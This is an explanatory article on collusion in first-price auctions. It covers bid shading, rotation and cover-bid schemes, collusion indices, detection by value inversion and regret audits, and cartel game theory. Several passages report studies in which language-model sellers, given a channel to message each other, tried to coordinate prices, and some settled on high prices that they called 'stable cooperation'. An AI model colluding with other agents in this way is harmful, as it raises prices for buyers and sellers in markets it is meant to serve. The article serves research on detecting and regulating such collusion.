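# Collusion among algorithmic and AI bidders in first-price auctions

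## First-price auctions, normal bid shading and collusion

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Governments and companies reverse this rule in procurement tenders, where the lowest offer wins and the buyer pays that amount. Whatever holds for bidding low in a sale therefore holds for quoting high in a tender. Bidders collude when they hold back from competing with each other. The money they gain comes from the seller in a sale and from the buyer in a tender.

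For most of the history of first-price auctions, the colluders were people, but software now places the bids in some markets. Simulations give conflicting results on whether these programs can end up bidding low together without being told to. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that simple learning algorithms drifted to bids far below what the item was worth. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced that result, but it disappeared when they changed the algorithm's settings or mixed in other popular algorithms. A low bid alone is weak evidence of collusion, because honest bidders in a first-price auction also bid less than the item is worth to them.

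### Why honest bidders shade

A bidder's value is what winning is worth to it. A bidder with value v that wins at price p makes a profit of v − p, and a loser makes nothing.

In a second-price auction, by contrast, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. *Auctions and Incomplete Information* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that a bidder in this format can do no better than bid its true value. If the highest rival bid is above that value, the bidder can win only by paying more than the item is worth to it. If the highest rival bid is below that value, a truthful bid already wins, and the winner pays the rival's bid, which it cannot change.

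The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so a bidder that bids its full value earns zero whether it wins or loses. Bidding less lowers its chance of winning but leaves it a profit if it wins. Economists call this bid shading, and a bidder can do it without contacting or trusting the other bidders.

How far to shade depends on the competition. The standard textbook setting gives each bidder a private value, which comes independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each bidder knows its own value and only the distribution of the others'. Take two bidders, and suppose the rival always bids half its value. A bid of b then wins whenever half the rival's value is below b, that is, whenever the rival's value is below 2b. For b up to 0.5 that happens with probability 2b, so the expected profit is

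2b(v − b) = 2bv − 2b².

The slope of this expression is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. If the rival bids half its value, a bidder's best reply is therefore to bid half of their own, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. The same is true for the rival, so neither bidder has a reason to change, and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 and its rival never bids more than 0.5. Bidding 0.8 earns the bidder nothing. Bidding 0.5 always wins and earns 0.3. Bidding 0.4 earns 0.4 per win but wins 80 per cent of the time, for an average profit of 0.32. Bidding 0.2 earns 0.6 per win but wins only 40 per cent of the time, so the average falls to 0.24.

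Brown University's course notes *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) extend the argument to n bidders. If all the others bid (n−1)/n of their values, the expected profit from a bid b is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹(v − b). Setting the derivative to zero gives (n−1)(v − b) = b, so the best bid is also (n−1)/n times v. Bidders therefore shade less when they have more rivals. Two bidders bid half their values, four bid three quarters and ten bid nine tenths.

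The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n+1), and the winner bids (n−1)/n of their value, so the seller's expected revenue is (n−1)/(n+1). That is 1/3 with two bidders and 3/5 with four. A second-price auction brings in the same amounts on average, since bidders bid their full values but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. More generally, by the revenue equivalence theorem, any two formats that always award the item to the highest bidder yield the same expected revenue if values are independent and bidders care only about profit.

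These figures are the competitive benchmark for this setting: the bids, profits and revenue expected if every bidder acted independently in a single auction. Real bidders miss this benchmark for reasons unrelated to collusion. People in laboratory auctions shade their bids too little, so they bid above it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs human bidding patterns from the summary statistics of older experiments. It puts the average gap between bids and theory at about 25 per cent of the expected equilibrium bid in first-price auctions, against about 6 per cent in second-price ones. A group of people bidding exactly at the benchmark is therefore bidding lower than people usually do.

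Bichler and colleagues point out that advertising software cannot calculate the equilibrium, because it has no information on its rivals' values or, often, on how many rivals there are. It has to learn what to bid from experience. It also may not be maximising profit, since advertisers commonly judge their buying agents on return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. Bichler and colleagues calculate that when bidders have that goal, a first-price auction with few competitors raises less revenue than a second-price auction, even in equilibrium. A fall in revenue after a seller switches to first-price is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

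### When everyone knows the value

Most of the simulations use a simpler setting. Two bidders compete repeatedly for identical items, and every item is worth exactly 1 to each bidder. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's version, bids come in steps of 0.05 and the highest allowed bid is just below 1.

When both bidders know that the item is worth 1 to each of them, they have almost no reason to shade their bids. Suppose both bid 0.20 and a coin toss settles ties. Each earns 0.80 half the time, or 0.40 on average. A bidder that moves up one step to 0.25 wins every time and earns 0.75. The rival then has the same reason to bid 0.30, and so on, until competition pushes bids to the top of the grid, at about 1, and almost all the profit goes to the seller.

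When both bidders are known to value the item at 1, a winning bid of 0.50 is far below the benchmark and needs explaining. But with two bidders and random private values, 0.50 is the highest bid an honest bidder makes. Researchers can set known values in a simulation, but a seller in a real market usually cannot see bidders' values. This is why Bichler and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell from field data whether bids are in equilibrium.

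### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit collusion rests on communication or agreement. Bidders who coordinate in this way form a cartel, or in the language of auction theory a ring. Tacit collusion arises from repeated play without either: two bidders who will meet again tomorrow may each work out that outbidding the other today will start a fight, and hold back. (Competition law attaches its own meaning to "agreement", and the legal line does not fall exactly where the economic one does.)

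Writers on algorithms use the term "tacit collusion" somewhat more broadly. Banchio and Skrzypacz call an outcome tacit-collusive when bids settle well below value, although their algorithm keeps no record of the rival's past bids and nobody designed it to reward or punish. They define collusion by its result, so anyone who thinks collusion requires a threat will want more evidence than low bids. Much of the argument over the simulations depends on this difference in definition.

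In the known-value setting, two bidders can earn much more by colluding than by competing. If one bids 0.10 while the other bids 0.05, and they swap roles every time, each earns 0.90 in every second auction, an average of 0.45. If they compete at 0.95 and split the ties, each averages 0.025. However, the bidder whose turn it is to lose could bid 0.15 and earn 0.85. Breaking the scheme in this way is called defection. Other bidders can deter it through punishment, a response that makes defection unprofitable, such as a return to competitive bids.

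### The common schemes

That example combines two of the four schemes that the OECD (2025) lists in its guidelines on rigged public tenders. The first is bid rotation, in which bidders take turns to win. The turns need not be equal, since a cartel may share out contracts by monetary value or in proportion to each firm's size. The second is cover bidding. The losing 0.05 is a cover bid, meant to make the auction look competitive. In procurement, a cover bid is higher than the designated winner's, plainly too high to accept, or subject to terms the buyer is certain to refuse.

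The third scheme is bid suppression, in which a firm declines to bid or withdraws a bid it has already made. Sometimes every firm does this at once, hoping the buyer will change the specifications or award the contract to one of them without a tender. The fourth is market allocation, in which firms divide up customers, regions or types of contract and don't compete for each other's share. Cartels combine these schemes, so a firm that has ceded a region may still submit cover bids there.

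A bidder who agrees to lose wants something in return. In a rotation scheme, the reward is the next contract. Otherwise, it can be a side payment of money or favours between members. The OECD mentions subcontracts from the winner, cash, and invoices for work that nobody did. Auction theorists call a ring strong if it can make such transfers and weak if it cannot. Villamil and Kertész (2026) observe in *Recurrent losers* that firms rewarded with future contracts may alternate between winning and losing, whereas firms rewarded in other ways may lose repeatedly. Separate bidders with a common owner need no reward, because the profit reaches the same people whichever bidder wins.

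Villamil and Kertész study public works in the Philippines, where a World Bank investigation of road contracts had earlier found bid patterns that pointed to collusion, and witnesses said that winners were arranged in advance and losers were compensated. Villamil and Kertész cite an estimate that public procurement worldwide is worth US$13 trillion a year, and a European Commission figure that collusion can raise costs by up to 60 per cent.

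According to the OECD, markets suit cartels better when they have few bidders, little entry, identical products, a strong focus on price, and frequent, predictable tenders. Repeated tenders give every cartel member a turn to win. If one member cheats, the others can punish it by competing for the contracts they had reserved for it.

### Where software bids today

Online advertising holds frequent auctions for similar items. When somebody opens a web page, the seller auctions the chance to show that person an advertisement, called an impression, and advertisers' software bids for it. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) reports a volume of hundreds of billions of impressions a day, with the sale usually finished less than a tenth of a second after the user's action. No human can bid that fast. The software estimates what an impression is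 worth from signals such as device, location and time of day (Rijo, *Explaining algorithmic*, 2026), and then decides what to offer.

First-price rules came to this market late. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining first price*, traces the change to header bidding, which lets a website collect and compare prices from several exchanges. Under second-price rules, an exchange that held bids of $8, $5 and $3 would pass on $5.01 and lose to any exchange that passed on more. Google, the last big holdout, completed the switch for its Ad Manager exchange in late 2019. By that December the first-price share was close to 100 per cent, up from about 40 per cent in January, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining bid shading*. There may be more holdouts than this suggests, since Bichler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some exchanges still offered second-price auctions. The Media Rating Council notes that most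 of the money spent in advertising auctions now bypasses these open exchanges and goes through closed systems that search, social media and retail platforms run under their own rules.

Bidders in this market routinely shade their bids by large amounts. In Rijo's worked example, an impression is worth $8.00 to the advertiser and the seller's minimum is $2.00. The buying software predicts from past auctions that about $3.20 will be enough to win, and bids $3.45, which is 43 per cent of the impression's value, without any collusion. The predictions use information from the exchanges. Google promised in 2019 to tell buyers, after each auction, the minimum bid that would have won. In simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, this kind of feedback made learning algorithms compete harder.

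There is much less public evidence of algorithmic bidding outside advertising. Wholesale car auctions have moved online, and *ADESA enhances proprietary digital auction offering* (Zulovich, 2026) reports that ADESA, a subsidiary of the car dealer Carvana, added a new product to its digital wholesale platform in June 2026. But people can still choose every bid in an online auction, and public evidence of software doing so is hard to find for vehicles. It is also hard to find for public procurement, where the known cartels consist of human-run firms. Results about algorithms apply most directly to advertising, and only by analogy to tenders for roads or school meals.

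### Learning bidders and language-model bidders

The research studies two quite different kinds of program. The first, a learning bidder, adjusts its bids by trial and error from its own results. In the simplest version, it keeps an estimate of the profit from each possible bid. It usually plays the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, and after each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it used. It has no model of the auction, and its bids may take many thousands of rounds to settle. Q-learning, the method in the best-known simulations, works this way.

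A language-model bidder is an agent built on a large language model. Shah and colleagues gave theirs written instructions containing the auction rules, a value, and the goal of maximising expected profit, with no training for the task. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, bid almost exactly at equilibrium, while the older and weaker models bid further from it. When a capable language model bids far below equilibrium, inexperience is therefore a less convincing explanation than it would be for a learning bidder in its early rounds.

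Commercial use of such agents is at an early stage. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, describes advertising agents that receive a goal, break it into steps and may negotiate a price, but finds limited evidence for them and notes that they still stop before any money is transferred. Unlike bidders that rely on a table of profit estimates, language-model bidders can read and write, so an experimenter can give them a channel for messaging their rivals before they bid.

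## How bid shading and collusion are measured

Honest bidders shade their bids too, so a measure of collusion has to separate the shading that competition explains from the shading it doesn't. The simplest measure is the shading ratio, the share of its value that a bidder holds back:

(v − b)/v

A bidder that values an item at 0.8 and bids 0.2 has a shading ratio of 0.75. In the uniform private-value setting, n competing bidders each hold back 1/n of their value, so against one rival the competitive ratio is 0.5. The remaining 0.25 is excess shading. In the known-value setting, the competitive ratio is close to zero, so nearly all shading is excess.

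Averaging shading ratios over all bids can exaggerate how much the seller lost. In a rotation scheme, the cover bids have the highest ratios, but the price depends only on the winner's bid.

### The collusion index

To measure the money, researchers rescale an outcome so that different auctions become comparable:

index = (observed − competitive) / (fully collusive − competitive)

The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the best outcome the bidders could reach together. The outcome can be the bidders' joint profit or the seller's revenue, and research on pricing algorithms mostly uses profit. A worked example shows that this choice matters a lot in auctions.

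Take n bidders with uniform private values between 0 and 1 and no minimum price. Out of an average highest value of n/(n+1), competition gives the seller (n−1)/(n+1) and leaves the bidders 1/(n+1) between them. A perfect cartel always sends in the member with the highest value, who wins for practically nothing, so the cartel earns n/(n+1). Now suppose that the members rotate blindly. They take turns to win whatever their values happen to be, and the winner again pays practically nothing. The value of a member chosen this way averages 1/2, and so does the cartel's profit. The profit index is

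(1/2 − 1/(n+1)) / (n/(n+1) − 1/(n+1)) = 1/2

for every n. The seller's revenue has fallen from (n−1)/(n+1) to zero, as low as it can go, so the revenue index is 1.

The table below gives the figures per auction for two bidders, including those for a milder scheme in which both bid a quarter of their value.

| Conduct | Seller's revenue | Bidders' joint profit | Profit index | Revenue index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
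| Competition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bid a quarter of value | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blind rotation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Perfect cartel | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The revenue index is more useful to a seller. Blind rotation and quarter-value bidding are equally profitable for the bidders, but the seller collects half its normal revenue under quarter-value bidding and nothing under blind rotation. The profit index is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much a cartel has gained, and so how strongly its members are tempted to keep it going. The difference between the two indices is waste. Under blind rotation with two bidders, the seller loses 1/3 and the cartel gains only 1/6. The other 1/6 is lost because the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. Under this scheme the cartel's gain is half the seller's loss for any number of bidders, so a fine equal to the gain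 would cover only half the loss.

This difference cannot appear in simulations with known values, where the item is worth 1 to everyone and always sells. Profit and revenue then add up to 1, so the two indices are identical. For example, if bidders take turns winning at 0.10, when the competitive bid is 0.95 and the lowest possible bid is 0.05, both indices are 0.94. A profit index from such a simulation therefore does not measure the waste that the same conduct would cause among bidders with different values.

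A minimum price, or reserve, changes the collusive end of the scale, because a ring that includes every bidder gets the item at the reserve price, as Schurter (2023) points out in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*. Human overbidding complicates the competitive end. If two people both bid 25 per cent above equilibrium, roughly the gap that Shah and colleagues calculated, revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and the revenue index is −0.25. If the pair then colluded just enough to bring their bids down to equilibrium, the index would be zero. For human bidders, a comparison group with no opportunity to collude is therefore a better baseline than the theoretical equilibrium.

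A high index does not identify the cause of a revenue shortfall. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) calls such shortfalls "bid suppression" to avoid presuming a cause. The same shortfall can occur because an algorithm explores too little, is saving a limited budget, or has learned to punish defection.

### When profit falls without competition

Joint profit can drop to the competitive level because bidders compete hard or because they bid badly, and a profit index doesn't distinguish between the two. The clearest evidence comes from simulated shops rather than auctions. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language-model sellers post prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The competitive price was 1.33 and the most profitable joint price was 2.05. When OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano ran all four sellers, the profit index averaged −0.15,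 which looks like competition slightly fiercer than the competitive benchmark. But the average price was 2.62, which gives 1.78 on an index built on price instead of profit. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices rose so high that many buyers stayed away. In two, prices fell below cost, and the other four ended near the monopoly profit.

In 4 of 20 runs, sellers running Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as stable cooperation. Lee reports the price index alongside the profit index and sorts runs into categories, because an average over such different outcomes may not describe any of them.

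The profit index also has no natural lower limit. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) ran two sellers on Gemma-9B, an open-weight Google model, and gave one of them an added sentence about a stagnating market and weakening demand. Demand had not changed, but the index fell from −0.15 to −3.84. They caution that index values summarise outcomes and do not establish collusive intent.

Conversely, a profit index can miss collusion that doesn't raise profits. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes markets in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Language-model sellers that could message each other attempted to coordinate more often, and their asking prices rose above the competitive level and drew closer together. But over 30 rounds they made less total profit than sellers that couldn't send messages, so they would look more competitive on a profit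 index.

Bidders in a first-price auction can have a negative profit index because they bid too low or too high. Two bidders who agree to stay below the reserve price win nothing, so their index is negative and the seller is also worse off. Bidders who bid more than their values also have a negative index, but the seller gains. Revenue and the number of unsold items, both of which Rawat records, distinguish the two cases.

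### Values that nobody can see

An investigator working with real bids has to infer the bidders' values before calculating most of these measures. The standard method is to assume that each bidder made its best bid and work backwards to the value that would explain it.

Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b, that is, how tightly they cluster there. A bidder facing n−1 independent rivals wins with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected profit is (v − b)G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. At the best bid the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

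v = b + G(b) / ((n−1)g(b)).

The last term is the amount of shading. If many rival bids lie just above b, g(b) is large and a small increase would win many more auctions, so a sensible bidder shades little. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of private values, with no assumption about its shape. *Empirical Implementation of Nonparametric First-Price Auction Models* (Henderson, List and colleagues, 2011) set out the steps. The analyst pools auctions with the same number of bidders, estimates G and g from the bids, and applies the formula to each bid. The result is sensitive to how much the analyst smooths the estimate of g and unreliable near the lowest and highest bids.

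With two honest bidders and uniform values, the method recovers each bidder's true value. Bids are uniform between 0 and 1/2, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula returns v = 2b. If both bidders instead collude and bid a quarter of their value, bids are uniform between 0 and 1/4, so G(b) = 4b and g(b) = 4, and the formula again returns v = 2b. A bidder with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.2 and appears to have a value of 0.4, so the investigator concludes that demand was weak.

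Every measure that relies on these inferred values is then also wrong. The shading ratio comes out at 0.5, the competitive figure, whatever common fraction of their values the two bidders bid. The revenue index is 0 when it should be 1/2, because competition between bidders with the inferred values would bring in 1/6, which is what the seller actually received. More data does not correct the error, because it comes from assuming that the bidders compete.

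Schurter shows that the problem persists when only some of the bidders collude. In his three-bidder example, the same bids are consistent with both competition and partial collusion. If all three compete, bidders 1 and 2 are bidding three fifths of their values, so a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.50. If those two form a ring against bidder 3, they are bidding half their values, so a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.60. The ring can appear competitive by choosing its cover bids carefully, and always bidding half of value is enough.

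Schurter addresses this problem by examining how bids respond when competition changes for an outside reason. Suppose a fourth bidder arrives and the ring member with a value of 0.60 raises its bid to 0.40. An analyst who assumes the bidders are competing would infer a value of 0.50 from the earlier bid and 0.56 from the new one. A new rival should not change the item's value to an existing bidder, so the shift is a sign of collusion. A seller can also create such changes in competition by varying the reserve price. Using this approach on timber auctions in British Columbia, Schurter estimated that collusion cut revenue at a typical sale by 6.6 per cent.

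*Testing for collusion in asymmetric first-price auctions* (Aryal and Gabrielli, 2013) uses a different method for procurement, where a bidder's cost plays the role of its value. It first shortlists bidders whose bids look unusual for competitive bidding. It then estimates each one's costs twice, once assuming competition and once assuming collusion, and tests whether the collusive estimates are lower. Schurter objects that the two estimation methods produce this kind of gap even when a bidder is not colluding, so under his assumptions the test would flag too many innocent firms. The objection looks strong, since the gap comes from the formulas rather than the bidder's behavior.

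### Win shares, alternation and gaps

Some measures use only who wins, not the bidders' values. The most basic is the win share, the fraction of auctions each bidder wins. Alone, it does little to distinguish competition from collusion, since two evenly matched competitors and two bidders in a rotation scheme each win about half the auctions. The order of wins is more informative. If n equal bidders compete independently in each auction, the winner changes from one auction to the next with probability 1 − 1/n, or half the time with two bidders, whereas under strict rotation it changes every time. Two equal competitors would alternate perfectly through a series of 20 auctions only once in 524,288 series on average.

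Bidders can still take turns winning without colluding. For example, a builder whose crews are busy on the last contract may bid high for the next one. Conversely, a cartel that draws its winner by lot produces a sequence of wins that looks competitive, and the test can also miss rings that pay their losers in cash.

The gap between the two highest bids can also provide some evidence of collusion. When two honest bidders have uniform values, their bids differ by 1/6 on average, half the average winning bid, and the gap varies widely because neither knows the other's value. In the alternating scheme with bids of 0.10 and 0.05, the gap is always 0.05. A constant gap suggests that the loser knew what the winner would bid. But the gap has to be considered with the price, because honest bids are also close together in the known-value setting, though near the top of the range instead of the bottom.

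Taking turns bidding high does not by itself reduce the seller's revenue. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider two bidders whose bids each range uniformly from 0 to 1. If the bids are independent, the winning bid averages 2/3. If one bidder always bids high when the other bids low, the winning bid averages 3/4, so the seller earns more. The seller earns less when the bids move together. If they are always identical, the winning bid averages 1/2. Rotation schemes cost the seller money because the designated winner also bids low.

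By the same arithmetic, each bidder's own bids have exactly the same distribution in all three cases, so shading measures based on one bidder's record can't tell the cases apart. Xu and colleagues prove that if the shared influence on the bids is drawn anew each round, no test that looks at one bidder at a time flags this conduct more often than it flags honest bidders. Detecting it requires comparing bidders with each other, for instance by correlating the part of their bids that public information doesn't explain.

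All these statistics also depend on who counts as a separate bidder. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of squared market shares, so it is 0.5 for two equal bidders and 1 for a single bidder. In auctions to build blocks on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, and measured concentration more than tripled when they grouped the identities by operator.

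### Regret-based audits

Inverting bids to recover values assumes that bidders are in equilibrium. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that bids in frequent advertising auctions often move in cycles and do not look like equilibrium play. An alternative is the weaker assumption that bidders do not keep passing up available profit over time.

Regret is the extra profit that a bidder would have made by bidding differently while its rivals' bids stayed as they were. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the bidder's record with the best single bid it could have made throughout. Swap regret, which Hartline's co-authored papers call calibrated regret, is stricter. It takes all the auctions in which the bidder bid, say, 0.05, checks whether some other bid would have earned more in those auctions, and repeats this for every bid level. Over T auctions,

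R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(bₜ)) − u(bₜ)],

where u is the profit in that auction and σ is any rule that replaces each bid level with another.

In the earlier example of two bidders who alternate wins, suppose the item is worth 1 to both. The winner bids 0.10 against 0.05 and could not have done better. The loser earns nothing but would have earned 0.85 by bidding 0.15. Each bidder loses half the auctions, so its swap regret is 0.425 per auction, almost as much as the 0.45 it earns.

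The calculation deliberately leaves out the retaliation that a bid of 0.15 would have provoked. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat outcomes that rest on such threats as collusive, so fear of a price war does not excuse a bidder for passing up an immediate profit. They propose that regulators require firms to show that their pricing algorithms' swap regret shrinks towards zero. A firm can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, because algorithms with that guarantee already exist. The regulator can check compliance from logged data, without the source code.

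They insist on swap regret because best-in-hindsight regret, a weaker test, misses some collusion. In their example, two sellers charge 0.66, but one can recognise buyers with low valuations and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero or less. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which swap regret detects. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the problem can also arise without private information, because one seller can steer a common type of learning algorithm into high prices while both sellers keep their best-in-hindsight regret close to zero.

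How much data an audit needs depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who has every bid from a first-price auction can calculate exactly what a different bid would have earned, but one who has only a single firm's log must estimate this from the times the algorithm tried other prices. The 2024 version of the audit therefore required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being used. The 2025 version drops that requirement and uses worst-case assumptions about prices the firm never tried. The audit still needs a lot of data, and in the 2024 analysis halving the allowed regret roughly quadruples the amount, so the method suits advertising auctions far better than road tenders.

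Regret is also hard to judge when an auditor doesn't know a bidder's value, because the auditor can only look for some plausible value at which the regret is low. The alternating bidder's swap regret is 0.425 if the item is worth 1 to it, but only 0.0125 if the item is worth 0.15. In the second case, the bidder appears to be competing sensibly for an item of little value.

Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation of two sellers using Q-learning, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003, and it would pass. Neither seller had misreported its costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator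 investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case work the audit was meant to save.

A firm can also fail an audit without colluding, because an algorithm that optimises badly has high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because better algorithms are easy to obtain. That may be fair to a large advertising platform, but the audit then tests competence as well as competition, so failing it does not prove that a firm belongs to a cartel. If the auditor raises the threshold to allow for the noise in honest bidding, the bidders described by Xu and colleagues, whose bids move together, can pass too. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correlation added no regret beyond what the noise already produced.

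## What game theory says about forming and keeping a bidding cartel

To profit at the seller's expense, a cartel must choose one member to win and keep the others from outbidding that member. The choice is difficult because members know only their own values for the item and must rely on what the others say theirs are. Once the winner is chosen, a member who agreed to lose can still outbid them. The theory starts with a single auction, where the members have no future auctions to bargain over.

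### Picking a winner without side payments

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares cartels that can make side payments with cartels that cannot. It shows that without side payments, a cartel can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* (Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues) explains that the members all bid the reserve price, and the seller's tie-breaking rule picks one of them at random.

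A cartel has trouble identifying which member values the item most because members can exaggerate without penalty. Suppose two members value the item at 0.8 and 0.6, and the cartel lets whoever reports the higher value win at a price near zero. Each member then gains by exaggerating, so the cartel can't learn their values from the reports. Members could back up their claims by bidding more, but the seller would collect the extra money.

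A short calculation shows how much this costs the cartel. Let Q(v) be the chance that a member with value v wins. If members report truthfully, a member with a slightly higher value gains the extra value times its chance of winning, so profit rises with v at the rate Q(v). Averaged over all the values a member might have, its expected profit is the average of

Q(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the share of values at or below v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. For uniform values between 0 and 1, the fraction equals 1 − v, which is largest at low values. On this formula the cartel would like to favour members with low values, but then a member with a high value would report a low one. The best it can do is give everyone the same chance, whatever they report. With two members Q is 1/2, and this blind selection earns each of them 1/4 on average, halfway between the 1/6 from competition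 and the 1/3 from a perfect cartel.

The result depends on how values are distributed. *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) restates the theorem with the condition that (1 − F(v))/f(v) falls as v rises. If the fraction rises instead, as it can when a few values are far above the rest, a cartel without side payments cannot improve on competition, because choosing a winner without regard to values would too often pass over a bidder with a very high value.

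A reserve price also reduces the gain from collusion. In Aoyagi's figures for two bidders with uniform values, perfect collusion gives each member 0.167 more than competition when there is no reserve, but only 0.021 more when the reserve is 0.5.

### Paying the losers

Side payments solve the reporting problem by making members pay for claiming a high value. The cartel first holds a private auction, called a knockout, among its members. The winner then bids the reserve price in the real auction while the other members sit out, and it pays them part of its gain.

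Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, give a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for cartel members to report their values truthfully. If the cartel includes every bidder and there is no reserve, the member with the highest report pays an organiser the second-highest report, and the organiser pays every member an equal share of what it expects to collect. With two members whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the lower value averages 1/3, so each member receives 1/6.

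In the example, the member with a value of 0.8 pays the organiser 0.6, wins the item for almost nothing, and gains 0.2 plus its 1/6 payment. The member with a value of 0.6 gets only its 1/6. If it had reported 0.9, it would have won but paid 0.8 for an item it values at 0.6. Across all possible values, each member gains 1/3 on average, the most the cartel can achieve. The organiser breaks even only on average. It collects 0.6 and pays out 0.33 here, but it makes a loss in other auctions.

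Most real cartels leave some bidders out. Leyton-Brown and colleagues designed a cartel for first-price auctions in which outsiders do not know how many bids the cartel has withheld, and several cartels may operate at once. Members and outsiders both gain at the seller's expense, so an outsider who suspects such a cartel has little financial reason to report it.

### Why defection tempts more when the winner pays its own bid

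We have assumed so far that the losers stay out as agreed, but whether they would do so voluntarily depends on the auction format. In a second-price auction, the member with a value of 0.8 can bid 0.8 and still pay almost nothing, because the other member has withdrawn. If the other member broke the agreement, it would have to bid more than 0.8 to win, and it would lose 0.2 by paying 0.8 for an item worth 0.6 to it.

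In a first-price auction, the designated winner gains from collusion only by bidding low, which tempts the other member to outbid it. If the designated winner bids 0.05, the other member can bid 0.06 and earn 0.54. The designated winner could remove the temptation by bidding 0.6, the other member's value for the item, but would then earn only 0.2. If the two had competed, it would have bid 0.4, beaten its rival's bid of 0.3 and earned 0.4, twice as much.

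Marshall and Marx formally compared rings that control their members' bids, for example by submitting them, with rings that can only recommend bids and arrange payments. A ring with control can suppress all competition among its members in both first-price and second-price auctions. A ring without control can still do so in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one, where more than one member has to bid and the bids have to be close together. The winning bid must be high enough to discourage other members from outbidding it, and a second bid just below it stops the designated winner from bidding less. Marshall and Marx suggest looking for such pairs of bids as a test for collusion.

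Lopomo, Marx and Sun (2011) proved in *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions* that, in simple settings, a ring that cannot control its members' bids gains nothing compared with competing. Their numerical examples suggest that the same holds in some more complex settings.

It is also hard for a ring to control all of its members' bidding, because a member may use a shill, someone who bids on its behalf under another name. Marshall and Marx found that shills reduce a ring's profit in first-price auctions but do not change their results for second-price auctions. Undetected shills can also disrupt the ring that Leyton-Brown and colleagues designed.

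First-price rules can deter collusion even when bidders cannot break their agreements. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan's *Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions* models one bidder offering another a bribe to stay out of the auction, where a rival that accepts must stay out. In a second-price auction with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first bidder offers half its value, up to a maximum of 1/3, and the rival accepts if the offer is at least a third of its own value.

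In a first-price auction, the predicted outcome is that no bidder offers a rival a bribe not to compete. This assumes that nobody bids above value and that bribes never jump or fall as the bidder's value rises. If bribes rose smoothly with value, a tiny offer would signal a tiny value, and a rival who refused it would expect weak competition and bid next to nothing. A bidder with a high value could then make a tiny offer and win almost for free if the rival accepted, or with a very low bid if the rival refused. Offers would therefore stop being believable signals of value. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, because a rival who refuses bids its own value whatever it believes about the other bidder.

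### Patience and punishment

Bidders who meet repeatedly can deter defection without controlling each other's bids, because a defector risks losing future profits. Whether that risk is enough to deter a bidder depends on the discount factor δ, the weight the bidder gives to profit one auction later.

Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate the minimum δ for two bidders who both value every item at 1. Bids come from a grid of m equally spaced levels, from b₁ = 1/(m+1) to bₘ = m/(m+1). With m = 19, the steps are 0.05 and the highest bid is 0.95. In the simplest scheme, both bid b₁ in every auction and a coin toss decides the winner. If either ever bids more, both bid bₘ in every later auction.

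Each bidder earns (1 − b₁)/2 per auction by keeping to the scheme. Profits in later auctions count for δ, δ² and so on, so the whole stream is worth (1 − b₁)/2 divided by 1 − δ. A defector moves up one step to b₂, wins for certain and earns 1 − b₂ once. After that it earns only (1 − bₘ)/2 per auction. The scheme holds if

(1 − b₁)/(2(1 − δ)) ≥ (1 − b₂) + δ(1 − bₘ)/(2(1 − δ)).

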